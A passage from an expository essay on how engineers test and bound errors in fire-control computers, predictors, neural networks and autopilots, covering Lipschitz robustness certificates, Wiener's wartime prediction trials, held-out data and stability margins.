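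He answers that continuous functions describe an analog system, so it can contain "no hidden surprises": "Small changes in inputs will always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs." An engineer who designs the components to stay within their operating range, and tests that they do, can rely on mathematical analysis for the system's behavior within that range.

A digital system has separate states, and its behavior can change abruptly from one to the next. For example, a program that stores a target's speed in eight bits can handle every speed up to 255 correctly but record 256 as zero, and a test at 250 would not reveal the error. When digital systems were small, engineers tested every state. Computer circuits have far too many states for that, but they consist of many copies of a few small units, and engineers can test each unit exhaustively. Software has even more states and very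 little repetition, so Parnas concluded that neither method would work for it.

He also described hybrid systems, which combine both kinds of component. The Mark 1 was a hybrid because its gears and cams moved continuously but it also depended on hundreds of switches. For such a system, the engineer lists the switch positions and applies continuous mathematics within each. The Navy's full check of the wiring roughly followed this plan.

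### Between two test points

"Correspondingly small" carries most of the weight in that argument, and continuity alone does not justify it. A continuous curve has no jumps, but it can be as steep as you like. To say anything about an untested input, a tester needs a maximum slope, L. If the test points are a distance h apart, every input between them lies within h/2 of a test point, so

difference from the output at the nearest test point ≤ L × h/2

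Suppose a shell's time of flight never rises by more than 0.004 seconds per yard of range, and someone tests the machine every 500 yards. Any range between two test points is within 250 yards of one of them, so the output there can differ from the nearest tested output by at most 0.004 × 250, or one second.

A whole second is too much for setting a fuze. But the tester mostly wants to know how large the error is, and the same rule applies there. If the error changes by no more than 0.0001 seconds per yard, then between tests it stays within 0.025 seconds of its value at the nearest test point. The tester has to get that limit on the slope from knowledge of the machine, because test results can't rule out a narrow spike between two test points.

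### The other 129 million problems

With several inputs, their contributions to the bound add up:

difference ≤ L₁h₁/2 + L₂h₂/2 + …

The Navy ran fifteen problems on the Mark 1, and the first A problem had 17 settings. Testing every combination of a low, middle and high value for each setting would take 3¹⁷ problems, or about 129 million. At one problem a minute, day and night, that would take around 245 years. Even then, a setting could lie a quarter of its range away from the nearest tested value.

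So continuity cannot explain why fifteen were enough. The better explanation is that people knew the machine's structure. Apart from the differentials, the Mark 1 had 38 main computing mechanisms, and a typical one had two inputs. Three values of each input make nine combinations for one mechanism and 342 for all 38. The differentials between them only added and subtracted, in the same way at every setting. Someone who knew how the mechanisms connected could work out what the whole machine would do from what each mechanism did.

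In practice, the crew got much of this from the fifteen problems, because each one used a large part of the machine at once. If every problem gave 12 results, as the first did, the crew had 180 readings to compare.

The structure also limited how the machine could go wrong. In the B tests, mechanics looked for a scale error and a constant error. Each was a single number, so in principle two good readings were enough to find both. A mechanism with only these faults could not be right at 300 and 500 knots but wildly wrong at 400.

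A chipped gear tooth or a dent in a cam could do that, and the fifteen problems were poor at detecting such local damage. The B tests helped because the shafts turned continuously through many positions. Tests inside the operating envelope also could not show what happened outside it, such as in a dive too fast for the machine's mechanical stop.

### A smooth function for every program

Six years after Parnas resigned, DeMillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, disputed the idea that software lies outside ordinary mathematics. They proved that any software system that can be described as a set of steps between discrete states has a matching smooth function on the real numbers. The function gives the same result as the software at every legal state and is exactly as complex. They saw no reason in principle why engineers could not apply classical analysis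 to software.

A very small program shows what the theorem offers. Let the program take a whole number n and return 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. The function

f(n) = (1 − cos πn) / 2

is perfectly smooth and agrees with the program at every whole number. It rises and falls between them with a maximum slope of about 1.57. Now suppose a tester tries only the even numbers. The spacing is 2, so the bound allows the output to differ from the nearest tested result by 1.57. Since the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1, the bound rules out nothing. The tester sees zero every time and learns nothing about the odd numbers.

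DeMillo and Lipton were right that the distinction between continuous and discrete does not separate trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones. A program that evaluated the Mark 1's equations would respond as gradually as the Mark 1 did, apart from rounding. But their theorem puts no useful limit on the slope, which a tester needs. Parnas's argument holds up better as a claim about slopes. To turn one shaft a million times as far as another, a designer needs a long train of gears that anyone can see on the drawing, while a programmer can produce the same effect with a few characters.

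### Continuous but steep

Most neural networks belong with the analog machines in Parnas's division, because their outputs change continuously with their inputs. When a network names an object, its choice of the highest score can jump, but the scores themselves change continuously. A small change in the input can still produce a very large change in the output, because each layer can multiply the change it receives. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the whole network can magnify it more than a million times.

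Adversarial examples made the problem famous in the 2010s. Researchers found that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a network name the wrong object. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews this history, describes modern networks as still vulnerable to adversarial examples. It adds that measured robustness depends heavily on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do.

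The arithmetic of tolerances explains much of the effect. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose a score is simply a weighted sum in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.004, about one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel:

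√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels:

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

The first figure is a root-sum-square and the second is a worst-case sum, nearly 400 times as large. The worst case was an unlikely coincidence for a gear designer, but an attacker can cause it deliberately. A real network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but it behaves like one over very small distances. A tester who adds random noise to pictures may therefore find nothing wrong with a network that an attacker can fool easily.

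A camera used to find a runway may never face an attacker, in which case random sensor noise is a fairer test than the worst-case change to each pixel. Neither test represents fog or low sun well. These change thousands of pixels together, though not in the worst direction for each one, so the tester needs pictures taken in those conditions.

An error budget can still cover the equipment around the network. Suppose the network marks the two edges of a runway, and the distance to the runway is calculated from the width between the marks. If the runway is 2,000 metres away and appears 90 pixels wide, a 2-pixel error in the width puts the distance off by about 44 metres. An engineer can combine that with the errors of the camera and its mounting as before. But the network has no pins or gears with known tolerances, so its share of the error has to be measured on test pictures. The errors in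 the two marks can also be related, because both come from the same picture. Glare that shifts both marks equally to the left leaves the width unchanged, but if it pushes them apart, the two errors add.

### Limiting the slope by design

Developers can make attacks harder by training a network on attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, points out that this gives no formal guarantee. An attack that nobody has tried may still succeed. The alternative is to build a network with a known maximum slope, called the Lipschitz constant, which is the same L as in the bound for untested points.

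With L in hand, a tester can work out how much change a picture can take before the network's answer changes. The margin is the highest score minus the next highest. If no score can change by more than L for each unit of change in the picture, the margin can shrink by at most 2L, so the answer is safe within

certified radius = margin ÷ 2L

If the top scores are 7 and 4 and L is 1, the radius is 1.5. If L is a million, the radius is 0.0000015, and the guarantee is useless. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation needs only one run of the network. It also describes a decade in which slope-limited networks became more capable and the gap between observed and guaranteed robustness narrowed.

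*LiST* (2026) notes that finding the exact value of L for a network is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every large network. Multiplying the maximum slopes of the layers gives a safe upper limit, but it can be far too high, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. One remedy is to constrain each linear layer so that its slope is 1 almost everywhere, which makes the product 1 and the limit useful. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies this to a network that labels every pixel of a picture, which is close to what a runway finder does, and reports that the constraint adds little to the computation needed for training.

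Another approach bounds the slope of all the layers together. This can be more accurate, but the calculation becomes unwieldy as networks grow. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, split the calculation into smaller, randomly chosen pieces and ran it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained the largest slope-limited networks, some with one to two billion weights. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and with a large enough radius. For changes of size 1 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this type.

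Certified accuracy can understate a network's true robust accuracy, because a picture may be safe even though the bound can't show it. Accuracy under attack can overstate it, because the attack may have missed the worst change. *LiST* explains that the true figure lies between the two. If a network has a certified accuracy of 50% and gets 70% right under the best known attack, its true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

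If a network has few inputs, a limit on its slope can let testers bound its output between test points as tightly as the Navy could have wanted. Suppose a network replaces the cams for time of flight and takes only the range as its input. If its slope is at most 0.004 seconds per yard and a tester runs it at every yard, every output in between will be within 0.002 seconds of the nearest tested one. Researchers have also proved properties of a larger network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions.

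The method works poorly for pictures because the distances between them are too large. The size of a change to a picture is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. If a change of size 1 is spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs, each value moves by 0.0026, less than one step of brightness. A smudge on the lens that covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts every colour value by half its range has a size of about 17. Another photograph of the same runway, taken a moment later, may be further away than that. The certified regions around the test pictures are therefore so small that nearly every picture the camera takes in service will fall outside them.

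The system can calculate a new radius for each picture as it arrives, but a large radius is no evidence that the answer is right. A network that confidently mistakes a taxiway for the runway can also get a large radius. There is also a limit to how large the radii can be. If two pictures differ by 0.5 and need different labels, no network can label both correctly and give each a radius above 0.25. A network that has to make fine distinctions must therefore have outputs that change sharply in response to some small changes in the picture.

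Text changes in discrete steps, with no inputs in between. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the slope with the largest change in output that the smallest possible edit, such as changing one character, can cause. Limiting that change for every input would be enough to guarantee robustness. But changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction, in which case a model whose output barely changed would be making a mistake.

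## Testing predictors on recorded and live aircraft tracks

The Navy's test problems and the Army's tolerance calculations showed how closely a gun computer followed its equations, but not whether aircraft flew the way the equations assumed. The Mark 1, for example, gave a correct solution only if the target held its course and speed until the shell arrived. Engineers had to record aircraft in flight to find out how well pilots held course and speed.

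A recorded track shows where the aircraft went after any given moment, so a tester can check a predictor against it without firing a shell. The tester feeds the predictor the track up to that moment, reads its prediction for 20 seconds later, and compares it with the aircraft's recorded position. The tester can then run a rival predictor on exactly the same flight.

Over twenty seconds, even a very gentle turn, with a sideways acceleration of one fiftieth of gravity, puts an aircraft about 43 yards from where straight flight would have taken it.

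### Weights fitted to a flight

In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1942) reported a test of this kind on his own predictor. Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under contract to the National Defense Research Committee, which funded much of America's wartime weapons research. His first design did well on straight stretches of a track but overshot enormously at corners. Making it steadier at corners made it less accurate elsewhere, so he turned to statistics to find the best compromise.

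The statistical method starts from the aircraft's positions at one-second intervals. Wiener calculated their autocorrelation, a measure of how strongly the movement in one second is related to the movement some seconds later. He also had to separate the aircraft's real motion from the mistakes of the crew tracking it. The data showed very little oscillation with a period of about 13.5 seconds, so he treated slower swings as flight and faster ones as tracking error. From the slower part he calculated the weights that would make the average squared error as small as possible. The version he tested in December 1942 used the last ten seconds of track:

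predicted position = present position + w₀d₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₉d₉

Here d₀ is the distance moved in the last second, d₁ the distance moved in the second before that, and so on. Each of the two horizontal coordinates had its own ten weights. Because the weights came from data rather than a designer's rule, the predictor was a tiny learned system. Mindell compares Wiener's device to a one-dimensional neural network.

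Its rival, the memory-point method, extended a straight line from a remembered position through the present one:

predicted position = 3 × present position − 2 × position 10 seconds ago

If the aircraft has moved 1,000 yards in the last ten seconds, the simple rule adds another 2,000. This is equivalent to setting all ten of Wiener's weights to 2, so the test would show whether fitting the weights to data improved predictions enough to justify the effort. But the simple rule multiplied tracking errors. If each of the two positions is independently wrong by 5 yards, the prediction is wrong by about √(15² + 10²), or 18 yards.

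### From the laboratory wall to real aircraft

Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow first tried statistical prediction in a laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall while a person tried to follow it with a second spot, using a control that Bigelow had deliberately made misleading. The machine predicted where the person's spot would go. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project for the committee, tried it in July 1942 and said it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read." Mindell recounts that Warren Weaver, who ran the committee's fire control work, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle."

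Success with the spots of light showed that the method could find regularities in a person's movements, but nobody yet knew whether aircraft tracks had similar regularities. The committee wanted to find out before it built anything, and the Army's Antiaircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, gave Wiener the recorded tracks of two flights, courses 303 and 304.

### Courses 303 and 304

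Wiener fitted his weights to course 303 and used them on both courses. He counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within 40 yards of the aircraft.

| | Course 303 (used for fitting) | Course 304 (not used for fitting) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, Wiener's method | 43 | 48 |
| Hits, memory-point method | 41 | 53 |
| Method that was closer more often | Wiener's, 67% of the time | Memory-point, 57% of the time |

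On course 303 the statistical predictor was closer in 90 of 134 comparisons but produced only two more hits, which Wiener judged hardly enough to justify new apparatus. On course 304 it produced no extra hits. He wrote that a prediction method has to work on courses other than the ones used to design it, which is why engineers now use held-out tests.

The results also showed that ranking predictors by error can differ from ranking them by hits. Wiener's method had a smaller mean-square error than the memory-point method on both courses, although only slightly on 304, and was closer 54% of the time overall. But it scored 91 hits to the memory-point method's 94.

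An invented example shows how this can happen. Predictor A misses by 30, 30, 30 and 300 yards, and predictor B misses by 50 yards every time:

mean square of A = (30² + 30² + 30² + 300²) ÷ 4 = 23,175

mean square of B = 50² = 2,500

Predictor A scores three hits and predictor B scores none, but B looks far better on squared error because squaring gives A's one wild miss more weight than all the other errors combined.

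Wiener knew about this problem before he ran the test. The Army wanted hits, but he had no manageable mathematics for maximising them, whereas mean square error is easy to minimise. He pointed out that mean square error is a poor measure of both large and small errors. A shell that bursts 100 yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away, and cutting an error from 20 yards to 15 gains nothing, because both are hits. Course 303 made the problem worse because its early predictions were much less accurate than the later ones. They dominated the fit, and much of the improvement came from turning very large misses into smaller misses.

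Counting hits within 40 yards (120 feet) was also an indirect measure of damage. The committee added a footnote to Wiener's report, citing a calculation for a British gun. With one assumed spread of aiming errors, about a fifth of the rounds that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet from the aircraft, because bursts at that distance were very numerous even though they rarely did harm. The 40-yard count was still much closer to what the Army cared about than the mean square was.

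### How little two courses could settle

In January 1943 Wiener compared three prediction methods. The first used a fixed memory point at the start of the track, and the second used a point that stayed 10 seconds behind the aircraft. The third statistically corrected the sideways error of a straight-line prediction, using the full method without the 10-second limit.

| Course | Hits, fixed memory point | Hits, memory point 10 seconds back | Hits, statistical correction |
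|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |

The fixed point did badly on course 303 because that course curved conspicuously. The statistical method lost to the moving memory point by 72 hits to 77, even though it had an unfair advantage this time, because Wiener had fitted it to both courses and had no held-out course left. Both of these methods also scored only about half as many hits on course 303 as their counterparts had in December. Wiener gave no reason for the drop, but the hit count evidently depended on more than the choice of predictor.

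He also noticed that it was easy to find statistical methods that did slightly better on one course or the other, but not on both. This is overfitting, where the weights pick up the peculiarities of one flight along with whatever is common to all flights. The memory-point method had little to overfit because its only adjustable number was the length of its memory, and changing that from 10 seconds to 6 or 20 made little difference.

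The 134 comparisons on course 303 overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 134 independent comparisons would be. Each prediction uses 10 seconds of past track and is checked 20 seconds later, so each comparison spans 30 seconds of flight. The whole course lasted under three minutes, enough for only five spans that don't overlap. A single gust or pilot correction could affect dozens of predictions.

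Counting courses instead of predictions gives a better idea of how much data the comparison needed. In December, Wiener's method gained 2 hits on one course and lost 5 on the other. Two numbers are a poor basis for estimating spread, but they suggest that the difference varies by about 5 hits from course to course:

uncertainty in the average difference = 5 ÷ √(number of courses)

With 25 courses the uncertainty would be one hit per course, and with 100 it would be half a hit. This fits Wiener's advice to have tens of courses, and probably hundreds, before anyone built the statistical predictor. He did not press for them during the war, because any great improvement was too far off to matter.

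The recorded positions also had errors. The trackers measured only angles and assumed that the aircraft stayed at a constant height. Whenever it climbed or sank, the record showed a sideways or forward movement that never happened, so both predictors were tested against a partly false track.

In December, Wiener nevertheless concluded that existing predictors were already close to the best that any imaginable apparatus could do at long range, mainly because an aircraft has plenty of time to change its path in 20 seconds. His conclusion is plausible, and the gentle turn above supports it, but two courses were too few to establish it. His weights were also optimal only for mean-square error, so another method might have scored more hits.

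The committee ended the project that January. Mindell describes Wiener's predictor as marginally more effective than the simpler design on the recorded tracks. That is true of its mean-square error and of how often its prediction was closer, but it scored slightly fewer hits.

### Artificial courses that everyone could share

At the start of the war, nobody could numerically compare two antiaircraft directors, as the Army called its gun computers. In July 1941 Preston Bassett, president of the main supplier, Sperry Gyroscope, said that standard testing procedures would be the most valuable thing the committee could provide.

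The Barber-Colman Company had begun building a dynamic tester, a machine that fed a director the smooth, error-free inputs of an imaginary flight and compared its outputs with the ideal ones. The shapes of metal cams determined the flight. To switch from a dive-bombing attack to evasive action, the testers had to change the cams, and cutting a new set was slow and introduced errors.

Stibitz proposed replacing the cams with punched paper tape. Five holes across the tape could encode 32 shaft positions, and a motor turned the shaft until it reached the one on the tape. A typist could copy a tape exactly, so every laboratory could run the same flight. But somebody had to work out the numbers. A typical test had three inputs and three correct outputs, lasted about 150 seconds, and needed 20 points per second:

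6 × 150 × 20 = 18,000 points

A thorough test of a new director took about sixty courses, or more than a million points. According to Mindell, people at the time estimated that calculating them would take one skilled person with a calculating machine three years. Cesareo (1982) explains in *The Relay Interpolator* that the equipment had to be ready sooner, so Stibitz suggested a computer built from relays, the electrical switches used in telephone exchanges. People calculated one point for each second of a course, and the machine filled in the other nineteen.

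Sixty courses were much closer than two to what Wiener had asked for. The artificial courses also had an exact answer at every moment, which the Camp Davis tracks did not. But because people had invented them, they could show how a director responded to a given manoeuvre but not how often pilots made it. Filling in nineteen of every twenty points also produced a smoother path than any crew would track. The testers could add a wobble, but only if they knew what sort was realistic.

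The dynamic tester soon became part of the Army's acceptance tests, and manufacturers wanted testers of their own. This made the results comparable and also made it possible to tune a director to the standard courses, much as a mechanic could adjust a Mark 1 to fit its test problems.

### Live runs without shells

For its live trials, the Antiaircraft Artillery Board had aircraft fly simulated bombing runs over Camp Davis while crews tracked them with a director. Recorders logged the director's orders to the guns and made a visual record of the aircraft. Unlike runs on a dynamic tester, live runs included the crew's actual tracking errors and the pilot's drift off course.

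It took a person about 40 minutes to analyse a typical set of readings. In May 1944 a dedicated relay computer with about 1,300 relays began analysing the board's runs, and it did the same job in two and a half minutes. Mindell describes two ways it could report the result. One was to calculate the correct gun orders and subtract them from the director's orders. This gave separate errors for bearing, elevation and fuze setting, which helped engineers find the cause of a fault. The other was to calculate where a shell fired on the director's orders would have burst, and measure the distance from there to the aircraft at that instant. This combined all the errors, but it allowed a direct comparison between directors and was close to what the gunners cared about.

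Since nobody fired, the shell's path came from the Army's firing tables. A non-firing run therefore tested the tracking and prediction but not the ballistics, and could not reveal a worn gun barrel or a bad batch of fuzes.

The Navy ran similar trials. The Naval Research Laboratory's 1950 report *Eight-Channel Digitar System* describes filming a box of dials every tenth or twentieth of a second while a fire control system followed a real target. At the faster rate, a 150-second run produced 3,000 frames. Someone had to read the dials at suitable intervals and punch the numbers onto tape before a relay computer could work out the errors. The laboratory developed its new recorder mainly to avoid this work.

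A trial of the director would not show whether the guns lagged behind their orders. The Navy tested this with a "dummy director", which sent artificial moving orders to the gun's drive while a recorder measured how closely the gun followed. A naval text on Gene Slover's website describes the procedure.

Photographic records also exposed errors that the Mark 1's routine tests could not catch. In 1944 testers used the records to compare the Mark 1 with the Mark 8, an electrical computer that Bell Laboratories had designed for the same job. *Defense Research at Bell Laboratories* (Higgins, Holbrook and Emling, 1982) reports that the comparison revealed errors caused by the Mark 1's approximations. The A tests missed these errors because they used the same approximations, which a separately designed machine need not share. When two machines disagree, at least one is wrong, but finding out which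 takes an exact calculation or a record of the target. If both designs make the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

### Holding out the right data

Developers of learned systems now usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights to a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set for a final check of the chosen version. Wiener had only two courses and had used both for fitting by January, so he had none left for a final check.

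If the test examples are independent and come from the same source as the examples in service, the arithmetic is reassuring. Suppose the runway network fails on 2% of 10,000 test pictures. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0014

or 0.14 percentage points. But suppose the pictures came from 20 landing approaches, with 500 from each. Pictures from one approach share the same runway, weather and angle of the sun, so the evidence may be worth little more than 20 independent examples, just as 134 overlapping predictions were worth far fewer. The remedy is to hold out whole approaches, and preferably whole airports, instead of picking pictures at random.

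A problem much like Wiener's with the mean square arises in training neural networks. The usual training method needs a measure of error that changes gradually as the weights change, so a developer might train the runway finder to reduce its average squared error in pixels. But an aircraft about to land needs the error to almost never exceed a certain limit. The developer may still have to train on the average squared error, but the tester can count how often the error exceeds the limit. In Wiener's case, counting the hits on course 304 revealed what the mean-square error had hidden.

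### When the data shift

A held-out test gives little evidence about how a predictor will perform in conditions that differ from those in the test data. Wiener's theory had the same limitation because it needed the statistics of flight to stay much the same from one track to another. He wrote that whether they did was a question of fact. Zadeh and Ragazzini (1950) relaxed some of the theory's assumptions in *An Extension of Wiener's Theory of Prediction*. Their predictor uses only a limited stretch of the past, and it allows the motion to include an unknown non-random part, such as a steady drift that differs from flight to flight. These changes make the theory more practical, but it still depends on pilots continuing to fly in much the same way.

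The simplest kind of shift is a change in how often each condition occurs. Suppose the runway finder fails on 1% of pictures in clear weather and 20% in fog. If 5% of the test pictures show fog, its overall failure rate is 1.95%. At an airport where 40% of approaches are foggy, it becomes

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

The network has not changed. A tester who recorded the two rates separately could have predicted the new figure. If the test had included no foggy pictures, the tester would have had no rate for them and could not have calculated it.

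Even a small, unintended difference between test sets can change the measured accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original recipe as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Their ranking mostly stayed the same, so the old test was still a fair guide to which networks were better, but not to how often they would be right on new pictures. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, and that years of tuning to the old test set were not the main cause of the drop.

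A network can also rely on cues that help only at the sites its data came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and measured how often a network gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems did so 93% of the time on held-out X-rays from those systems, but only 82% of the time at a third. Pneumonia was far more common in the data from one of the two systems, and networks could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Recognising the system therefore improved the network's score only on X-rays from those two systems.

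In gunnery, the predictor itself could cause the shift. In its preface to Wiener's report, the committee pointed out that if gunners became deadly enough against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. The recorded tracks would then no longer represent how the targets flew. Wiener thought that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more was too sharp for any predictor to be worth building. A learned system that detects fraud or enemy aircraft has the same problem because its targets, unlike a runway, can change their behavior to avoid detection.

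An antiaircraft predictor has one advantage over many learned systems. Twenty seconds after each prediction, the aircraft's actual position shows how large the error was, so a crew can track the errors and notice when they grow. An airline could check a runway finder in a similar way, since the touchdown point shows where the runway was in the earlier pictures. For a network that reads X-rays, the correct diagnosis may take days to arrive, or may never arrive if the patient was sent home as healthy.

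## Testing stability on the bench, in simulators and in flight

A recorded track could test a predictor because the prediction had no effect on where the aircraft flew. An autopilot changes the flight, so once it moves a control differently from the pilot who made the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Engineers therefore had to test the autopilot and the aircraft together as a feedback loop, which can fail even when every part of it is accurate.

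Suppose that once a second an autopilot turns an aircraft by the full heading error it has just measured. An error of 4 degrees disappears in one step. Now let every measurement arrive one second late:

new error = present error − gain × error one second earlier

With a gain of 1, the errors run 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and then repeat indefinitely. This happens even though the measurements and turns are exact, because each turn corrects an error that has since changed. With a gain of 0.5, the errors run 4, 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0 and shrink toward zero, while with a gain of 1.2 they grow.

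### Minorsky's trials on the New Mexico

Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer, met this kind of oscillation in 1923, when he tried to make the battleship USS New Mexico steer itself. He had published a theory of automatic steering the year before, which Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, sets out. It starts from an equation for the ship's turning:

inertia × turning acceleration + resistance × turning rate + k × rudder angle = disturbance

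If the rudder responds only to the heading error, only the water's resistance damps the ship's swings. Resistance grows more slowly than inertia as ships get larger, which is why such steering had worked reasonably well on small vessels and badly on big ones. To add damping, Minorsky made the rudder respond to the rate of turn as well, much as a good helmsman counters a swing before the ship reaches its course.

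He also worked out how a delay in reading the heading error reduces damping. If the controller responds to the heading error with strength m and to the rate of turn with strength n, an error reading that is T seconds old weakens the response to the rate of turn from n to roughly n − mT. A long enough delay cancels the damping. The formula holds only for delays much shorter than one swing of the ship. The theory covers only small deviations, because nobody had a general formula for the forces on a ship in a large turn.

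At first the New Mexico settled into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size, swinging 2 degrees to either side of her course. These trials lasted only a few minutes because the ship was on fleet manoeuvres. Minorsky concluded that he could either strengthen the response to the rate of turn or add a response to the turning acceleration, and he chose the latter because it was easier to install. With a more permanent version in place that September, the rudder indicator on the bridge stopped moving, because the rudder moved no more than 2 or 3 degrees and the indicator could not show less than 5. These results don't show how much straighter the ship steered, because the earlier 2-degree figure was for her heading, not her rudder.

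The Navy removed the equipment anyway. One of its captains said the crews at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering." The Sperry Company's rival system sold widely, although one of the company's directors called its method of checking a ship's swing "an unscientific dodge" that he had been unable to explain mathematically. Minorsky showed in 1937 that the dodge responded to acceleration. Ships had been using it for years by then, so its users had trusted it from experience, not analysis.

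### Reading margins from sine waves

Minorsky needed an equation for each part of his loop. An autopilot full of air jets, valves and sliding linkages was much harder to write down, but engineers could measure how it responded to a steady oscillation. This is a frequency-response test, and on a complete loop it goes as follows:

1. Disconnect the wire that carries the autopilot's commands to the aircraft's controls.
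2. Send a small sine wave down the aircraft's side of the wire and wait until the motion is steady.
3. Record the command that comes back from the autopilot. Divide its size by the size of the wave sent, and measure how far it lags, counting a full cycle as 360 degrees.
4. Repeat at other frequencies and plot both results.

For the delayed autopilot with a gain of 0.5, the results would be:

| Length of one cycle (seconds) | Size returned ÷ size sent | Lag (degrees) |
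|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.92 | 113 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 135 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 158 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 180 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 225 |

The lag excludes the deliberate reversal that makes a correction oppose an error. A lag of 180 degrees reverses the command a second time, so it pushes the aircraft the way it is already swinging. In a simple loop like this one, the oscillation then sustains itself if the wave also returns at its original size.

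The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before that happens. At a 180-degree lag the wave comes back at half size, so the gain can double:

gain margin = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, or 20 log₁₀ 2 = 6 decibels (dB)

This agrees with the arithmetic of heading errors, in which doubling the gain to 1 produced an endless swing with a six-second cycle. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where the wave comes back at full size. Here, that frequency corresponds to a cycle of about 12.4 seconds, and the lag is 133 degrees. The margin is therefore the 47 degrees left before the lag reaches 180, or about 1.6 seconds of additional delay.

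For more complicated loops, engineers need the rule that Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories published in 1932 for telephone amplifiers. They plot each result on a circular graph, with the size as the distance from the centre and the lag as the angle. They then check how the curve through these points passes around the critical point, where the size is 1 and the lag is 180 degrees. According to Mindell, telephone engineers, naval gunnery specialists, the Sperry Company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each had their own idea of stability between the wars, and the wartime fire control committee brought them together.

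A tester can run the procedure without opening the autopilot, which makes it the old practice best suited to a controller whose workings nobody can read. But it assumes that the loop is nearly linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output and a sine wave comes back as a sine wave. It also assumes that the aircraft's own response is known. There is no aircraft on the bench, so engineers measured the autopilot alone, then multiplied its size ratios by those of the aircraft and added the two lags.

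The aircraft's response could come from wind tunnel data or from flight. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's aviation research agency, compared several ways of getting it in *Application of several methods for determining transfer functions and frequency response*. The direct way is to move the controls in a sine wave during flight, at one frequency after another. Another way is to record the response to a single brief control movement. That movement contains many frequencies, which can then be separated mathematically.

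### Margins as requirements

Stability margins were easy to write into contracts because anyone could measure them. In 1975, MIL-F-9490D, the US Air Force's general specification for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft, required a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees for the aircraft's ordinary motions at normal operating speeds. At frequencies high enough to bend the structure, it required 8 dB and 60 degrees. The delayed autopilot above, with 6 dB and 47 degrees, would just meet the requirement for ordinary motions.

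A controller needs both gain margin and phase margin, because a change that improves one can reduce the other. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) reports a frequency sweep of three conventional controllers on a jet-powered drone, with a delay added to the control loop. The baseline had a gain margin of 4.22 dB and a phase margin of 22.7 degrees. A design that predicted the drone's motion raised these to 6.13 dB and 39.8 degrees. The third reached 46 degrees, but its gain margin fell to 3.18 dB, so a 44% rise in gain would have made it unstable. By the 1975 figures, which did not apply to this drone, the baseline falls short on both margins and each of the others on one.

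The result also depends on where the tester breaks the loop. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) analyses a common type of controller for which the gain at each control input can provably halve or rise without limit without making the system unstable. Once the designers add a disturbance estimator, the gain on the yaw-rate sensor can rise by no more than 32 dB, a factor of about 40, which is still ample. But testing one loop at a time can miss a failure caused by two modest changes together, such as a weak aileron and a slow rudder.

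### A real autopilot in a simulated aircraft

*Laboratory Investigation of an Autopilot Utilizing a Mechanical Linkage* (Seaberg, 1949) shows how well these methods worked on an autopilot that was far from linear. Seaberg, working for NACA, tested a pilotless-aircraft autopilot built around the gyroscope of a German V-1 flying bomb. The autopilot's designers had deliberately left about a fiftieth of an inch of slack in one linkage so that the aileron servomotor would respond earlier.

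Seaberg rocked the autopilot on an oscillating table at up to 5 cycles per second. At that speed, the motor lagged the table by 50 or 60 degrees without slack in the link, and usually by 10 degrees or less with it. The motor's motion was often not a sine wave, so he had to approximate it with the nearest one to get an amplitude and a lag. The results also changed with the size of the swing. According to the Nyquist plots, a version with a spring in the linkage would be at the edge of stability for swings of about 3 degrees and unstable for swings of 1.2 degrees.

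He then mounted the same autopilot in a roll simulator. This was a cradle that turned as the aircraft would have turned, according to an electrical model of its motion:

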